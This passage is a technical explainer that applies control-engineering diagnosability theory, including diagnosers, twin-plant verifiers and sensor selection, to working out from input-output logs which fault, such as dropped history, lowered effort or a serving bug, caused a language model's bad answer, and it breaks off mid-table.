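# Diagnosing Language Model Failures from Input-Output Logs: When Outside Observation Can Identify the Internal Fault

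## The problem: one bad answer, many possible causes

Fault diagnosis means inferring from a system's visible behaviour which hidden defect caused a failure. Control engineers do this for heating plants, car engines and chemical processes, using readings from a few sensors because they cannot see inside. A large language model, a program that continues text one small piece at a time, poses the same problem to anyone who sees only its inputs and outputs. The investigator has a record of the prompt and the answer, perhaps with a time and a model name, and wants to know why the answer was bad. That record is sometimes enough to identify the cause, but in other cases even the most skilled investigator could not identify it from the record alone. Control engineering has an exact theory, called diagnosability, of when the cause can be identified.

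Suppose a programmer working with a coding assistant decides in the morning that the project will store all times in UTC, and the assistant writes its code accordingly. After lunch it writes a function that uses local time, with no sign of the earlier decision. She still has the whole transcript and wants to know what went wrong.

The software around the model may have dropped the earlier part of the conversation, so the model never received the decision. The operator may have lowered the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate text the model generates before it answers. Someone may have added a demand for short replies to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends before the user's words, and the model may then have skipped the step that would have caught the mistake. A numerical bug on one server may have distorted the computation. The company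 may have changed the model's weights, the numbers set during training, while keeping the same product name. It is also possible that nothing is broken, because the model picks its words partly at random and can produce a bad answer by chance.

All six could look the same on her screen. Causes much like the first three occurred in one product within a few weeks of each other in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding assistant to a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, a lower default effort setting, and a new line in the system prompt.

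### From prompt to displayed answer

Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that people tend to blame "the model" as a whole for a bad answer, although several operations produce that answer and each can go wrong separately. Boman identifies five such operations.

The first is to tokenise. A fixed codec cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a finite vocabulary. Then comes the forward pass, in which the weights θ turn the token history z₁…z_t into a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary:

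ℓ_t = F_θ(context_L(z₁…z_t))

The subscript L matters for the programmer's case. It marks the longest stretch of history that the computation can take in, and a decision that falls outside that stretch has no influence on the scores at all. Next, a selection rule σ picks one token from the scores, usually with the help of some random bits r_t:

z_{t+1} = σ(ℓ_t; r_t)

The software appends the chosen token to the history and renders it as characters on the screen. The steps after tokenisation then repeat for each new token until the answer ends.

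The append step carries errors forward, because once the assistant has produced the token for "local", every later pass continues from it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe this effect in agents, which are systems that act on the model's output by running tools and reading the results. A small difference in one sampled token can grow into a different search query or code edit. The paper also points out that the whole step is deterministic once the weights, context, selection rule, numerical environment and state of the random-number generator are fixed. For diagnosis, the randomness can therefore be treated as an input that the user's transcript leaves out.

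Later passes condition on the token history, never on the characters that the render step displays. Boman stresses this in discussing chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model generates before its final answer. A product can hide that reasoning from the user while the model still depends on it, or show the user an old exchange that the model no longer receives. The transcript on the screen can therefore differ from the tokens the model conditioned on.

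Boman's pipeline starts from a finished prompt, but in a commercial service, software called the product layer must first build that prompt. It joins the system prompt to the conversation history, adds retrieved documents and descriptions of the available tools, and sets defaults such as the reasoning effort. After the model answers, the same layer parses the output to separate prose for the user from commands to run. Hydari and Iqbal treat context building and parsing as separate sources of variation, and observe that sending the same user message again does not repeat the model call if the assembled context has changed.

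Request routing, which sits between the product layer and the weights, determines which server handles a request. Large services run one model on several kinds of hardware, and the servers may differ in configuration. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 routing bug that sent some of the company's traffic to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there, and one user could get bad answers for days while another noticed nothing. Other customers' requests can also affect an answer, even on the right server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a server groups requests into batches, and how the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so (a + b) + c need not equal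 a + (b + c), and the same prompt can produce different answers depending on how many requests are batched together.

### Fault, failure and log

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard terms engineers use to distinguish a problem's cause from its appearance. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. For a language model, the bad answer is the failure, and the dropped history or the miscompiled sampling code is the fault.

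A fault does not always cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never reach the outside of a system, and they call a fault dormant as long as it causes no error. The history-dropping bug in Anthropic's assistant was dormant until a session had been idle for more than an hour. A failure can also occur without any fault, if the random draw alone produced it, so a list of candidate causes has to include the possibility that there is no fault.

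Fields define "failure" differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the international federation of control engineers (IFAC), reserves the word for a permanent interruption, so one bad answer would count only as a malfunction. The broader sense, which includes a single bad answer, suits language models better, because a service that answers the next prompt correctly has still failed on this one.

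The investigator has only the log, which records the sequence of prompts and answers and any metadata the interface returns. An investigator might use it for detection, which means establishing that some fault occurred, or for isolation, which means establishing which one. A programmer who notices that the assistant has been worse since Tuesday may have detected a fault, but she has not isolated it, so she cannot tell whether to restart her session, change a setting or wait for a repair.

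Isolating a fault is hard even with a much richer record than hers. For *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications from an earlier benchmark, AI-NativeBench. The faults included slow tools, corrupted tool responses and requests sent to the wrong agent. They then gave language models the execution traces, with the timing, status and content of each step, and asked for the type of fault. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right type 24.8% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. No model got both type and location right in more than 22% of cases. These models had no special training for the task, so a better diagnostician might do more with the same traces. But part of the difficulty lay in the evidence. A corrupted tool response, for example, stood out when Zhang and colleagues compared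 the faulty run with a clean run of the same task, and a diagnostician with a single trace can't make that comparison.

### Three levels of fault

It helps to sort faults by the part of the system that would need repair. Serving faults are in the software and hardware that run the model, including routing, numerical routines and token selection. Product-layer faults are in the system prompt, context management, defaults and tools. Faults in the trained weights are habits or gaps that training left, and they remain whichever company serves the model.

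| Candidate cause | Level | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped history | Product layer | Prompt assembly, before tokenisation |
| Lowered reasoning effort | Product layer | A setting sent with the request |
| Changed system prompt | Product layer | Prompt assembly, before tokenisation |
| Numerical error | Serving | Forward pass or token selection |
| Different weights | Trained weights | Forward pass |
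| Unlucky sampling | None | Token selection |

Faults at different levels can occur in the same stage. In the forward pass, the defect may be in the weights or in the code that multiplies them, and the two can be very hard to tell apart from outside. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. With the same weights and the same prompt, Google's Gemma 3 model totaled a food order at $29 under a trusted reference implementation and at $100 under vLLM. The cause was that vLLM misapplied sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can draw on earlier ones. The faulty answer proceeds in sensible steps but adds up wrong quantities, so anyone reading it alone would conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic. The bug cut the model's score on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% without producing an error message, and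 developers misdiagnosed it for months.

Silent bugs like this are common. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), a survey of serving software, found that more than 35% of bugs show up as something other than a crash, and it lists garbled characters, incoherent text, inconsistent outputs, abnormal lengths and repeated passages as signs to test for. Garbled characters give an investigator reason to suspect the software, but a plain loss of quality does not. Loss of quality was the most common symptom, at 43.8%, in the 70 resolved silent errors that Gu and colleagues collected from the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. The causes were spread almost evenly across the serving framework (30.6%), the code that defines the model (25.5%), low-level computing routines (24.5%) and numerical precision (19.4%). The sample holds only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, so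 the true proportions may differ. But a symptom this common, with such varied causes, narrows the search very little, and Gu and colleagues conclude that watching outputs alone gives little signal.

### Who sees what

Three parties may try to diagnose the programmer's bad answer, and each has a different log. The user has her own prompts, the answers as displayed and any notices the product shows her. An outside auditor can pool records from many sessions, or send the same prompt a thousand times and tally the answers. Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of Anthropic's assistant, as InfoQ (2026) reports, covered 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and documented a shift from researching first towards editing first. This is good evidence that the assistant's behaviour changed, but it does not by itself identify which of several changes inside the company was the cause.

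The operator has the code, the deployment history and the servers, and can rerun a request while recording the internal activations, but often lacks the user's conversation. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its privacy controls limit when engineers may look at users' exchanges, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs.

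### Events, runs and projections

Control engineers use a simple model called a discrete-event system to work out exactly what can be determined from a given log. The system is always in one of a set of distinct states, and it moves between them when events occur, such as a valve opening, a pump starting, or a pump breaking. A run is a sequence of events. Events that leave an entry in the log are called observable, and the rest are unobservable. Faults are unobservable, since a fault recorded in the log would need no diagnosis.

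*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the approach to work in the early 1990s at Ford, and at the University of Michigan with the building-controls firm Johnson Controls. Both companies had machines with few sensors and wanted to identify the broken part without taking anything apart.

*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) analyzes a small heating system with a pump, a valve and a controller. One sensor reports pressure at the pump and another reports flow through the valve. When the controller opens the valve and starts the pump, a healthy system shows both pressure and flow. If the valve has stuck closed, there is pressure but no flow, and if the pump has failed off, there is neither. An engineer can therefore tell the two faults apart from the logs. Without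 the pressure sensor, both faults show only "no flow", and the engineer can't tell which one occurred. A valve stuck open can't be detected even with both sensors as long as the pump works, because this controller never runs a healthy pump against a closed valve, so the readings match those of a healthy system.

The operation that turns a run into a log is called projection: go through the run, delete every unobservable event and keep the rest in order. Two runs of the coding assistant might be

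- prompt 1, answer 1, *history dropped*, prompt 2, answer 2
- prompt 1, answer 1, *effort lowered*, prompt 2, answer 2

If the second answer contains the same mistake in both runs, the log shows "prompt 1, answer 1, prompt 2, answer 2" for each, so the faults are observationally equivalent in this log. Changing what gets recorded can make them distinguishable. Anthropic in effect made such a change when it announced its lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product, which made that event observable to users who saw the dialog.

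Deleting the contents of log entries can harm diagnosis as much as deleting the entries themselves. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, planted faults in automated workflows, including 60 cases in which the wrong customer's records appeared in the output. A diagnostic program found all 60 from the raw traces, but none after standard redaction removed customer identities. It found all 60 again when the export stated whether the records belonged to the requested customer, without identifying that customer.

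The diagnostic question can now be put exactly. Write L for the set of all runs the system can produce, healthy and faulty, P for the projection and w for the log in hand. The runs that could have produced the log are

E(w) = { s in L : P(s) = w }

If E(w) contains a run with no fault, the investigator has not detected a fault, because the log could have come from a run without one. If every run contains some fault, but one has a dropped history and another a numerical error, the investigator has detected a fault without isolating it. Isolation requires every run to contain a fault from the same class, which is a group of faults that the diagnosis need not tell apart. (The valve in the heating example has two separate stuck-closed events, and somebody who only has to order a new valve can put them in one class.) Diagnosability, roughly, is the guarantee that every fault in a class will be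 recognized with certainty within a bounded number of events after it occurs.

Two conditions in this formulation matter especially for language models. First, L has to include every fault that might have occurred, because an investigator who omits one can confidently reach a wrong answer. Second, random token selection puts many fault-free runs into E(w), since even a healthy model will occasionally produce almost any mistake. The programmer wants to know whether her transcript is consistent with only one fault class from a full list of what could have gone wrong. A single bad answer is not enough to narrow the six candidates above to one.

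## The diagnosability condition and how it is checked

An engineer can check diagnosability before anything goes wrong, using only a description of how the system can behave and what its log records. Sampath and colleagues published the definition in 1995, in a companion to their paper on heating systems. The definition covers every run the system can produce, so a particular log may still be enough to identify a fault even if the system is not diagnosable.

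### The definition

The engineer first sorts the possible faults into classes. Write Σ_fi for the fault events in class i, and Ψ(Σ_fi) for the runs in L whose last event is one of them. L/s stands for the ways in which a run s can continue, and |t| for the number of events in a continuation t. Barthel (2009), in *Hierarchical Fault Diagnosis for Discrete Event Systems*, a thesis that also turned the theory into software, gives a condition equivalent to this:

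(∀i)(∃n_i)(∀s ∈ Ψ(Σ_fi))(∀t ∈ L/s) [ |t| ≥ n_i ⇒ D ]

D: every run in E(P(st)) contains a fault of class i

If a fault of class i occurs in a run and at least n_i more events follow, then whatever those events are, every run that would have produced the same log must also contain a fault of class i.

The bound n_i is fixed before the run, so the same number must work for every occurrence of the fault and every possible continuation after it. If a single faulty run can continue indefinitely while producing the same log as a fault-free run, the system is not diagnosable, even if most faulty runs can be identified immediately. The bound also counts unobservable events, so the log may have grown by fewer than n_i entries when the fault becomes certain.

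The engineer chooses the fault classes, and Barthel notes that one reason to put faults in the same class is that they may be impossible to tell apart. Merging classes can make an undiagnosable system diagnosable, but never the reverse, because a look-alike that contains another fault from the same class no longer counts as a counterexample. If all faults are in one class, the condition requires only detecting that a fault occurred, but a coarser diagnosis supports fewer decisions.

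### A toy assistant

A real coding assistant has too many states to list, so this example uses a toy version small enough to check by hand. Three faults can occur while it waits for a query. At most one occurs in any run, and nobody repairs it.

| Condition | Events that repeat |
|---|---|
| Healthy | query, good answer |
| f1, history dropped | query, cache miss, bad answer |
| f2, effort lowered | query, bad answer |
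| f3, corrupted token selection | query, foreign characters |

A cache miss here means the server looks for the saved conversation and doesn't find it. Real faults are less regular than those in the toy example, and a real model with lowered effort would still answer many queries well. The toy example leaves out that randomness, and including it requires a probabilistic version of the theory.

If the log omits cache misses, it repeats "query, bad answer" after either f1 or f2 for as long as the session lasts. However large n₁ is, an f1 run longer than n₁ still has the same log as some f2 run, so neither {f1} nor {f2} is diagnosable. The merged class {f1, f2} is diagnosable because bad answers never occur in healthy runs or f3 runs.

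| Log records cache misses? | Fault class | Diagnosable? | Smallest n_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | {f1} | No | – |
| No | {f2} | No | – |
| No | {f1, f2} | Yes | 3 |
| No | {f3} | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | {f1} | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | {f2} | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | {f3} | Yes | 2 |

The 3 in the table comes from f1, because a query, an unlogged cache miss and a bad answer must all occur before the log differs from a healthy one. If the log also records cache misses, a miss identifies f1, and a bad answer without a preceding miss identifies f2.

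The same condition also lets an investigator rule faults out. A good answer in the toy's log proves that no fault had struck before the query it answers, though one may have struck since. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that, in general, a single observer can detect every fault within D steps exactly when the observer of a healthy run can always certify that the run was free of faults up to D steps ago. Suppose every fault is detected within D steps. If a healthy run's log also fitted a run with an older fault, that log would already prove a fault, which is impossible because the healthy run has none.

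### What the definition assumes

The standard theory assumes that the system never halts, so from every state some further event is possible. Barthel describes this as a simplification, but without it a fault can satisfy the condition even when no log could reveal it. The condition examines only continuations of at least n_i events. If the toy system always crashed silently right after a fault, there would be no such continuations, and the fault would satisfy the condition automatically. Real sessions can also end before a fault shows in the log, even in a system that passes the test. For example, if a user closes the window after the system loses her history but before its next answer, the log looks healthy.

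The theory also assumes that the system has no cycle of unobservable events. Suppose that after f1 the server could retry its search for the saved conversation any number of times without logging the retries. The log would still end at "query", as it does when a healthy assistant is about to answer, so no n₁ would be large enough. Rintanen's *Diagnosers and Diagnosability of Succinct Transition Systems* gives a similar example in which any number of unobservable events can come before the event that reveals the fault.

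An unbounded detection delay is different from permanent ambiguity, as an example from Bollig shows. After an error, the system may emit normal-looking output for any finite time, but must then switch to a telltale signal. Every error is eventually detected with certainty, but no single delay bound covers all of them. Yoo and Garcia, in *Event Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Uniformly and Nonuniformly Bounded Diagnosis Delays*, study weaker conditions that permit such delays. The example depends on the rule that the telltale signal must eventually appear. Bollig notes that in an ordinary finite-state model, which has no such rule about infinite runs, eventual detection already implies a common bound.

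### Waiting for an indicator event

Some faults show only when the system uses the broken part. A heating valve can be stuck for hours before the controller next tries to move it, and until then the readings may be normal. Such a system is not diagnosable under the 1995 definition, because a faulty run can continue for any length of time without the command that would expose the fault.

A slightly more realistic version of the toy example has the same difficulty. Suppose that a dropped history spoils only the answers that depend on it, and that some queries refer back to the history ("use the time format we agreed on") while others are fresh. After f1, the assistant still answers fresh queries well. If the user asks only fresh queries from then on, the log is the same as a healthy assistant's, so even the merged class {f1, f2} is no longer diagnosable.

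For such cases, Sampath and colleagues defined a weaker property, I-diagnosability, and they use only this version in their heating-system paper. The engineer assigns each fault class one or more observable indicator events, and the count towards n_i starts only after an indicator has followed the fault. In symbols, the continuation splits into t₁t₂, where st₁ ends in an indicator for class i, and D must hold whenever |t₂| ≥ n_i. If the back-referring query is the indicator, {f1, f2} passes again with n = 2, which allows for the cache miss and the bad answer.

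I-diagnosability doesn't require a fault to be detected if no indicator ever follows it. That exemption seems reasonable for dropped history, since losing a conversation does no harm as long as nobody uses it, but it would be a bad one for a fault that silently copied a user's files elsewhere.

### Building the diagnoser

Sampath and colleagues proposed the diagnoser, a machine that reads the log one entry at a time. After each entry, it holds the set of all states the system could be in, and labels each state with any fault that would have led there. In the version Yin (2019) describes in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, a fault has certainly occurred if all the states in the set are faulty, and certainly has not if all are fault-free. If the set contains both kinds, the log so far does not determine whether a fault has occurred.

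To build one for the toy, we label its nine states H0, H1, D0, D1, D2, E0, E1, C0 and C1. The letters stand for the assistant's condition: H for healthy, D for dropped history, E for lowered effort and C for corrupted token selection. A 0 means that the assistant is waiting, and a 1 means that it has received a query. D2 is the state after a cache miss.

Before the first log entry, the assistant may be in H0, or a fault may already have occurred without being logged, so the starting set is {H0, D0, E0, C0}. (Barthel's construction adds these unlogged faults only when the next entry arrives, which changes the sets slightly but not the verdict on diagnosability.) A query advances every state in the set: H0 becomes H1, E0 becomes E1, C0 becomes C1, and D0 becomes D1 or, if the unlogged cache miss has already happened, D2.

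The next entry now removes candidates. A good answer is possible only from H1, so the assistant must have been healthy when it answered. It returns to H0, from which any fault may strike again, and the set is back where it began. Foreign characters are possible only from C1 and leave {C0}. A bad answer is possible from D2 and E1, and leaves {D0, E0}. Following every possible entry from every set in this way gives the complete diagnoser, here with cache misses unlogged:

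| Set | Possible states and their faults | Next entry and resulting set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | H0 (none), D0 (f1), E0 (f2), C0 (f3) | query → 2 |
| 2 | H1 (none), D1 or D2 (f1), E1 (f2), C1 (f3) | good answer → 1; bad answer → 3; foreign characters → 5 |
| 3 | D0 (f1), E0 (f2) | query → 4 |
| 4 | D1 or D2 (f1), E1 (f2) | bad answer → 3 |
| 5 | C0 (f3) | query → 6 |
| 6 | C1 (f3) | foreign characters → 5 |

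A mixed set does not prevent diagnosis if later log entries resolve it. *Diagnosis* (2009), a software manual page by Barthel, Schmidt and Moor, gives a small example. A machine with a faulty sensor may signal "finished" while it is still working on a piece. After one such signal, an observer cannot tell whether the machine has finished or failed. A second "finished" signal in a row shows that it has failed, because a healthy machine would have had to start a new piece in between. The faulty machine is certain to send that second signal, so the system is diagnosable.

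Because the diagnoser has only finitely many sets, ambiguity that never resolves must appear as a cycle. The toy example has two cycles that mix faults with other possibilities, but only one violates diagnosability. In the harmless one, the diagnoser alternates between sets 1 and 2 as long as good answers keep coming, and f1 remains possible throughout. A run in which f1 has occurred cannot keep following this cycle, because f1 would produce a bad answer at the next query. So f1 stays in the set only because it could have occurred in the last few moments.

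By contrast, an f1 run can follow the cycle through sets 3 and 4 forever, going through D0, D1, D2 and back to D0, while an f2 run can follow it through E0, E1 and back to E0. Each pass adds "query, bad answer" to the log, and the set never shrinks. Such a cycle is called indeterminate because the real system can follow it forever either with or without the fault. Sampath and colleagues proved that a system is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle.

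If f1 and f2 form a single class, D0 and E0 carry the same label, so sets 3 and 4 are no longer ambiguous and the indeterminate cycle is gone. Logging cache misses also removes the cycle. A logged miss takes the diagnoser from set 2 to D2 alone, and a bad answer without a miss takes it to E0 alone, so no later set contains both faults.

### The verifier

The diagnoser follows all possible states at once, but a counterexample to diagnosability needs only two runs. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) uses this fact to avoid building the diagnoser. Its construction, often called the twin plant, runs two copies of the system side by side. A close variant from 2002 is called the verifier, and here "verifier" refers to both.

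Both copies start in the initial state. A logged event can happen only in both copies at once, so their logs are always identical. An unobservable event can happen in one copy while the other stays in its current state. The test for fault class i allows every event in the left copy but forbids faults of class i in the right one. It then searches for a path on which a fault of class i occurs in the left copy and the pair afterwards enters a cycle.

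For the toy with unlogged cache misses and the class {f1}, such a path is easy to find:

| Move | Left copy | Right copy | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | H0 | H0 | – |
| f1 on the left | D0 | H0 | – |
| f2 on the right | D0 | E0 | – |
| Query | D1 | E1 | query |
| Cache miss on the left | D2 | E1 | – |
| Bad answer | D0 | E0 | bad answer |

The last three moves return to the pair (D0, E0), so they can repeat forever. The left copy contains f1 and the right copy never will, so {f1} is not diagnosable.

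In the test for the merged class {f1, f2}, the right copy can have neither fault, so it is healthy or has f3. Once the left copy has f1 or f2 and both copies have received a query, the left copy can log only a bad answer, while the right copy can log only a good answer or foreign characters. The pair is stuck because the next logged events must differ. Every path after a fault ends this way, so the verifier finds no cycle and the class is diagnosable. Logging cache misses has the same effect in the test for {f1}, because from (D1, E1) the left copy can continue only with a cache miss, which the right copy can't match.

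The search for cycles is conclusive because there are finitely many pairs. If a faulty run and a look-alike can share a log for more steps than there are pairs, some pair must occur twice, and the steps between its two occurrences form a cycle that can repeat indefinitely. Conversely, any cycle after a fault can be repeated to produce look-alikes of any length.

Rintanen uses the same reasoning to limit how long a diagnosis can take. In a diagnosable system, no pair of states can repeat between the fault and the point where the diagnosis becomes certain. Since the order within a pair doesn't matter, a system with n states needs at most (n² − n)/2 further log entries. The limit for the nine-state toy system is 36, although two entries are enough. Other systems come much closer to their limit. Rintanen describes a family in which the delay reaches (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 − 1 entries, or 4,850 for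 100 states. Knowing that a system is diagnosable can therefore be of little practical use without also knowing the delay.

The original tests also need the assumption about silent cycles. Zhang (2021) traces this problem through the literature in the review *A unified concurrent-composition method…*. In the construction by Jiang and colleagues, the two copies advance only when something enters the log. If a fault leaves the assistant retrying silently forever, the pair cannot advance, so the search finds no cycle and the test passes a system that violates the definition. Cassez and Tripakis removed the need for this assumption in 2008 by tracking which copy makes each silent move. Zhang's version, which needs neither of the two standard assumptions, pairs the faulty part of the system with its healthy part and counts a cycle whenever the faulty copy keeps moving, even if the log has stopped.

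### What each test costs

The two constructions need different amounts of computation because one tracks sets of states and the other tracks pairs. With n states and k fault types, each state can carry any of 2^k combinations of faults, so there are n·2^k labelled states and 2^(n·2^k) sets of them. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states and doubly exponentially with the number of fault types. The toy example has 2⁷² sets, or about 5 × 10²¹, but the log can lead to only six of them. Many systems also stay far below the worst case, but Rintanen proves that for some systems every finite-state diagnoser must be exponentially large.

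The verifier for the toy has at most 9² = 81 pairs. Jiang and colleagues give the running time of their test as fourth order in the number of states and linear in the number of fault types, and Barthel writes it as

O(|X|⁴ · |Σ_o| · |F|)

where X is the set of states, Σ_o the set of observable events and F the set of fault classes. The fourth power arises because there are |X|² pairs and a step can lead from any pair to any other. The cost is linear in the classes only if the engineer tests them one at a time. A verifier that tracks all the classes together has to carry every combination of labels in both copies, which brings in a factor of 2^(4|F|). Separate tests lose nothing, since a system is diagnosable for a list of classes exactly when it is diagnosable for each of them.

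A verifier, however, only establishes whether diagnosis is possible. Diagnosing a live log takes a separate procedure, but it doesn't require building the complete diagnoser in advance. Yin points out that one can keep only the current set of possible states and update it in polynomial time when an entry arrives. The complete diagnoser is a precomputed table of exponential size that handles each entry in constant time. Chat log entries arrive seconds apart, so there seems to be little reason to build such a large table to process them faster.

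The test takes polynomial time in the number of states, which can itself be enormous. Sampath and colleagues build their heating model from a valve, a pump and a controller with four states each, which gives up to 64 combined states. Software described by 40 on-off variables can have 2⁴⁰ states, around a trillion, and a verifier for it could need 10²⁴ pairs of states. Rintanen shows that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. When a system is described by variables and rules instead of a list of states, testing diagnosability is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

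An engineer can run such a test on a coarse model of a language model service that keeps the distinctions relevant to the faults in question. Nobody could run it on the service's full state, which includes its weights, conversations and server load. The engineer therefore needs a way to obtain the coarse model.

### Why a "no" holds for every algorithm

The verifier returns "no" after examining a model of the system, without examining any particular method of diagnosis. One might suspect that a cleverer method could still succeed. Bollig proves that none can, by defining a diagnoser in the widest possible sense, as any function f that takes a log and returns 1 ("a fault has occurred") or 0. For a delay D, the function has to meet two requirements:

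- Detection: if a run contains a fault and at least D further steps have passed, then f returns 1 on its log.
- No false alarms: if a run contains no fault, then f returns 0 on its log.

Suppose the system is not diagnosable with delay D. Then there is a run in which a fault occurred D steps ago and a fault-free run with exactly the same log w. To detect the fault in the first run without raising a false alarm on the second, f(w) would have to be both 1 and 0, so f cannot exist. If the system is not diagnosable for any D, as is the case for the toy system with {f1}, waiting longer doesn't help.

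Bollig's observer can count time steps and so notices a blank where an unobservable event took place, whereas the projection used here deletes such events and leaves no blank. The proof doesn't depend on this difference, because it uses only the fact that the two logs are equal. It also works for isolation if we replace "a fault" with "a fault of class i".

The argument holds whether f is an engineer's judgement, a language model that reads the transcript, or a program with unlimited computing time and a perfect description of the system. Randomizing f doesn't help, because two identical logs give the same probability of an alarm, and that probability cannot be both 1 and 0. Conversely, if any f meets the requirements, so does the rule that returns 1 exactly when every run in E(w) contains the fault. A diagnoser that tracks the full set of possible states already follows this rule, so no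 method with the same model and log can reach certainty sooner.

The theorem rules out a method that is always right, but a method could still be right at a known rate. For example, if operators lowered the effort setting a hundred times as often as they lost a conversation, someone who blamed every "query, bad answer" on effort would usually be right. Probabilistic versions of the theory cover such methods.

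A "no" from the verifier also depends on the model it was given. Bollig observes that a model which hides details behind open choices may contain runs that the real system can't produce, and the look-alike could be one of those. An engineer can easily check whether both runs could really happen, because the verifier's cycle lists them event by event. For example, if lowering the effort setting always produced shorter answers, the f2 run in the toy example would be wrong as it stands, and a model that distinguished short answers from long ones might pass.

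A "yes" is harder to trust than a "no", since there is no pair of runs to inspect and the error may lie in something the engineer left out. With cache misses in the log, the toy example passes the check for all three faults. Suppose we add a fourth fault, in which new weights are served under the old product name, and it also produces repeated "query, bad answer" events. Every log that was proof of lowered effort then fits changed weights equally well, so the class {f2} is no longer diagnosable.

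## What the log records decides what can be diagnosed

Logging cache misses made two of the toy assistant's faults diagnosable without any change to the assistant. Operators make many such choices about what to record when they design a log, and users of a commercial interface see the results in the fields it returns.

### Adding and removing entries

Suppose an engineer extends a log so that it records everything it did before and some further events. Write P for the old projection and P′ for the new one. Deleting the extra entries from the new log gives back the old one, so any two runs that share a new log also share an old one. For every run s, therefore,

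E′(P′(s)) ⊆ E(P(s))

where E and E′ give the runs that fit the old and the new log. New entries can rule candidates out but can never bring any in. If every run that fitted the old log contained a fault of class i, so does every run that fits the new one. A diagnosable class therefore stays diagnosable, with the same bound n_i.

Removing entries from a log can make candidates that those entries ruled out possible again. Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, describe a system in which a fault is certain once event b has followed event a. The fault can be diagnosed from a log that records both events, but not from one that omits either. They add that if a fault can't be diagnosed from a log of every recordable event, it can't be diagnosed from any selection of those events.

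A log can also record two different events as if they were the same. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) covers observers who know that one of two events occurred but not which. For example, an interface might return the same error code for an overloaded server and a malformed request. Giving each problem its own code adds information to the log, just as an extra entry does, so it can't reduce diagnosability either.

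All this assumes that recording doesn't disturb the system and that the reader can use the whole log. An engineer reading by eye may well do worse with a million entries than with fifty.

### Finding the smallest sufficient log

Every kind of log entry takes up storage and may expose customer information, so operators have reason to record as little as they can. The sensor selection problem asks for the smallest set of observable events that keeps a system diagnosable. Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* that this problem belongs to a large family of hard search problems. The verifier can check any proposed set quickly, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional kind of event. A fast method that always found the smallest set could also be used to solve every other problem in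 the family quickly.

A less ambitious search takes little compute. The engineer starts with every kind of event in the log, removes one kind at a time, and restores it if the system is no longer diagnosable. One pass is enough to find a log from which nothing more can be removed, because a kind of event that is necessary in a larger log is also necessary in any smaller log drawn from it. *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation* (Jiang, Kumar and Garcia, 2003) gives polynomial-time algorithms that work from the top down or the bottom up, for properties that, like diagnosability, still hold when the log records more detail.

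The result has no superfluous entries, but it may not be the smallest possible. Suppose a lost conversation causes a cache miss and then a retry, a damaged one causes a checksum error and then a retry, and healthy sessions have none of these events. Logging retries alone is enough to detect that one of the two faults has occurred. But an engineer who removes retries first must then keep both cache misses and checksum errors.

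Finding a nearly smallest set may not be much easier. For the related problem of choosing sensors for a controller, *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) concludes that fast algorithms for finding good approximations most likely do not exist. But these results describe worst cases. If a coarse model of an assistant has 20 kinds of recordable event, they form about a million subsets, and a program could run the verifier on all of them. An operator is more likely to lack a complete list of faults than enough computing time.

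What the log records can change during a run. In Cassez and Tripakis's example, an observer can detect the fault with one sensor running at a time instead of two, by watching only for a until it occurs and then only for b. An operator could likewise save token-level data only after some warning sign that is easier to monitor. Checking whether a given switching rule (with finitely many states) preserves diagnosability takes polynomial time. Finding all the rules that allow diagnosis within a fixed delay is much harder, and Cassez and Tripakis treat it as a game. One player chooses what to watch, while the other tries to construct a faulty run and a healthy run that look the same.

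### Combining a user's log with an operator's

Bollig defines a property called codiagnosability for systems with several separate observers, such as a user and an operator. A system is codiagnosable if, within a fixed number of steps after any fault, at least one observer can be certain of the fault from their own log alone. A system can lack this property even when the observers' combined logs would reveal the fault. In one of Bollig's examples, a healthy run sends a signal to exactly one of two observers, and a faulty run sends none. An observer who receives nothing can't tell whether the other received the signal, but both would know immediately if they compared logs.

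A small change to the toy assistant shows the same effect. Suppose healthy sessions can also have cache misses, after which the server restores the conversation from a backup. Suppose also that requests at lowered effort bypass the cache and so never miss. The operator's telemetry records queries and misses but not whether an answer was good.

| Condition | User's log | Operator's log | Joined log |
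|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | query, good answer | query, sometimes cache miss | query, sometimes cache miss, good answer |
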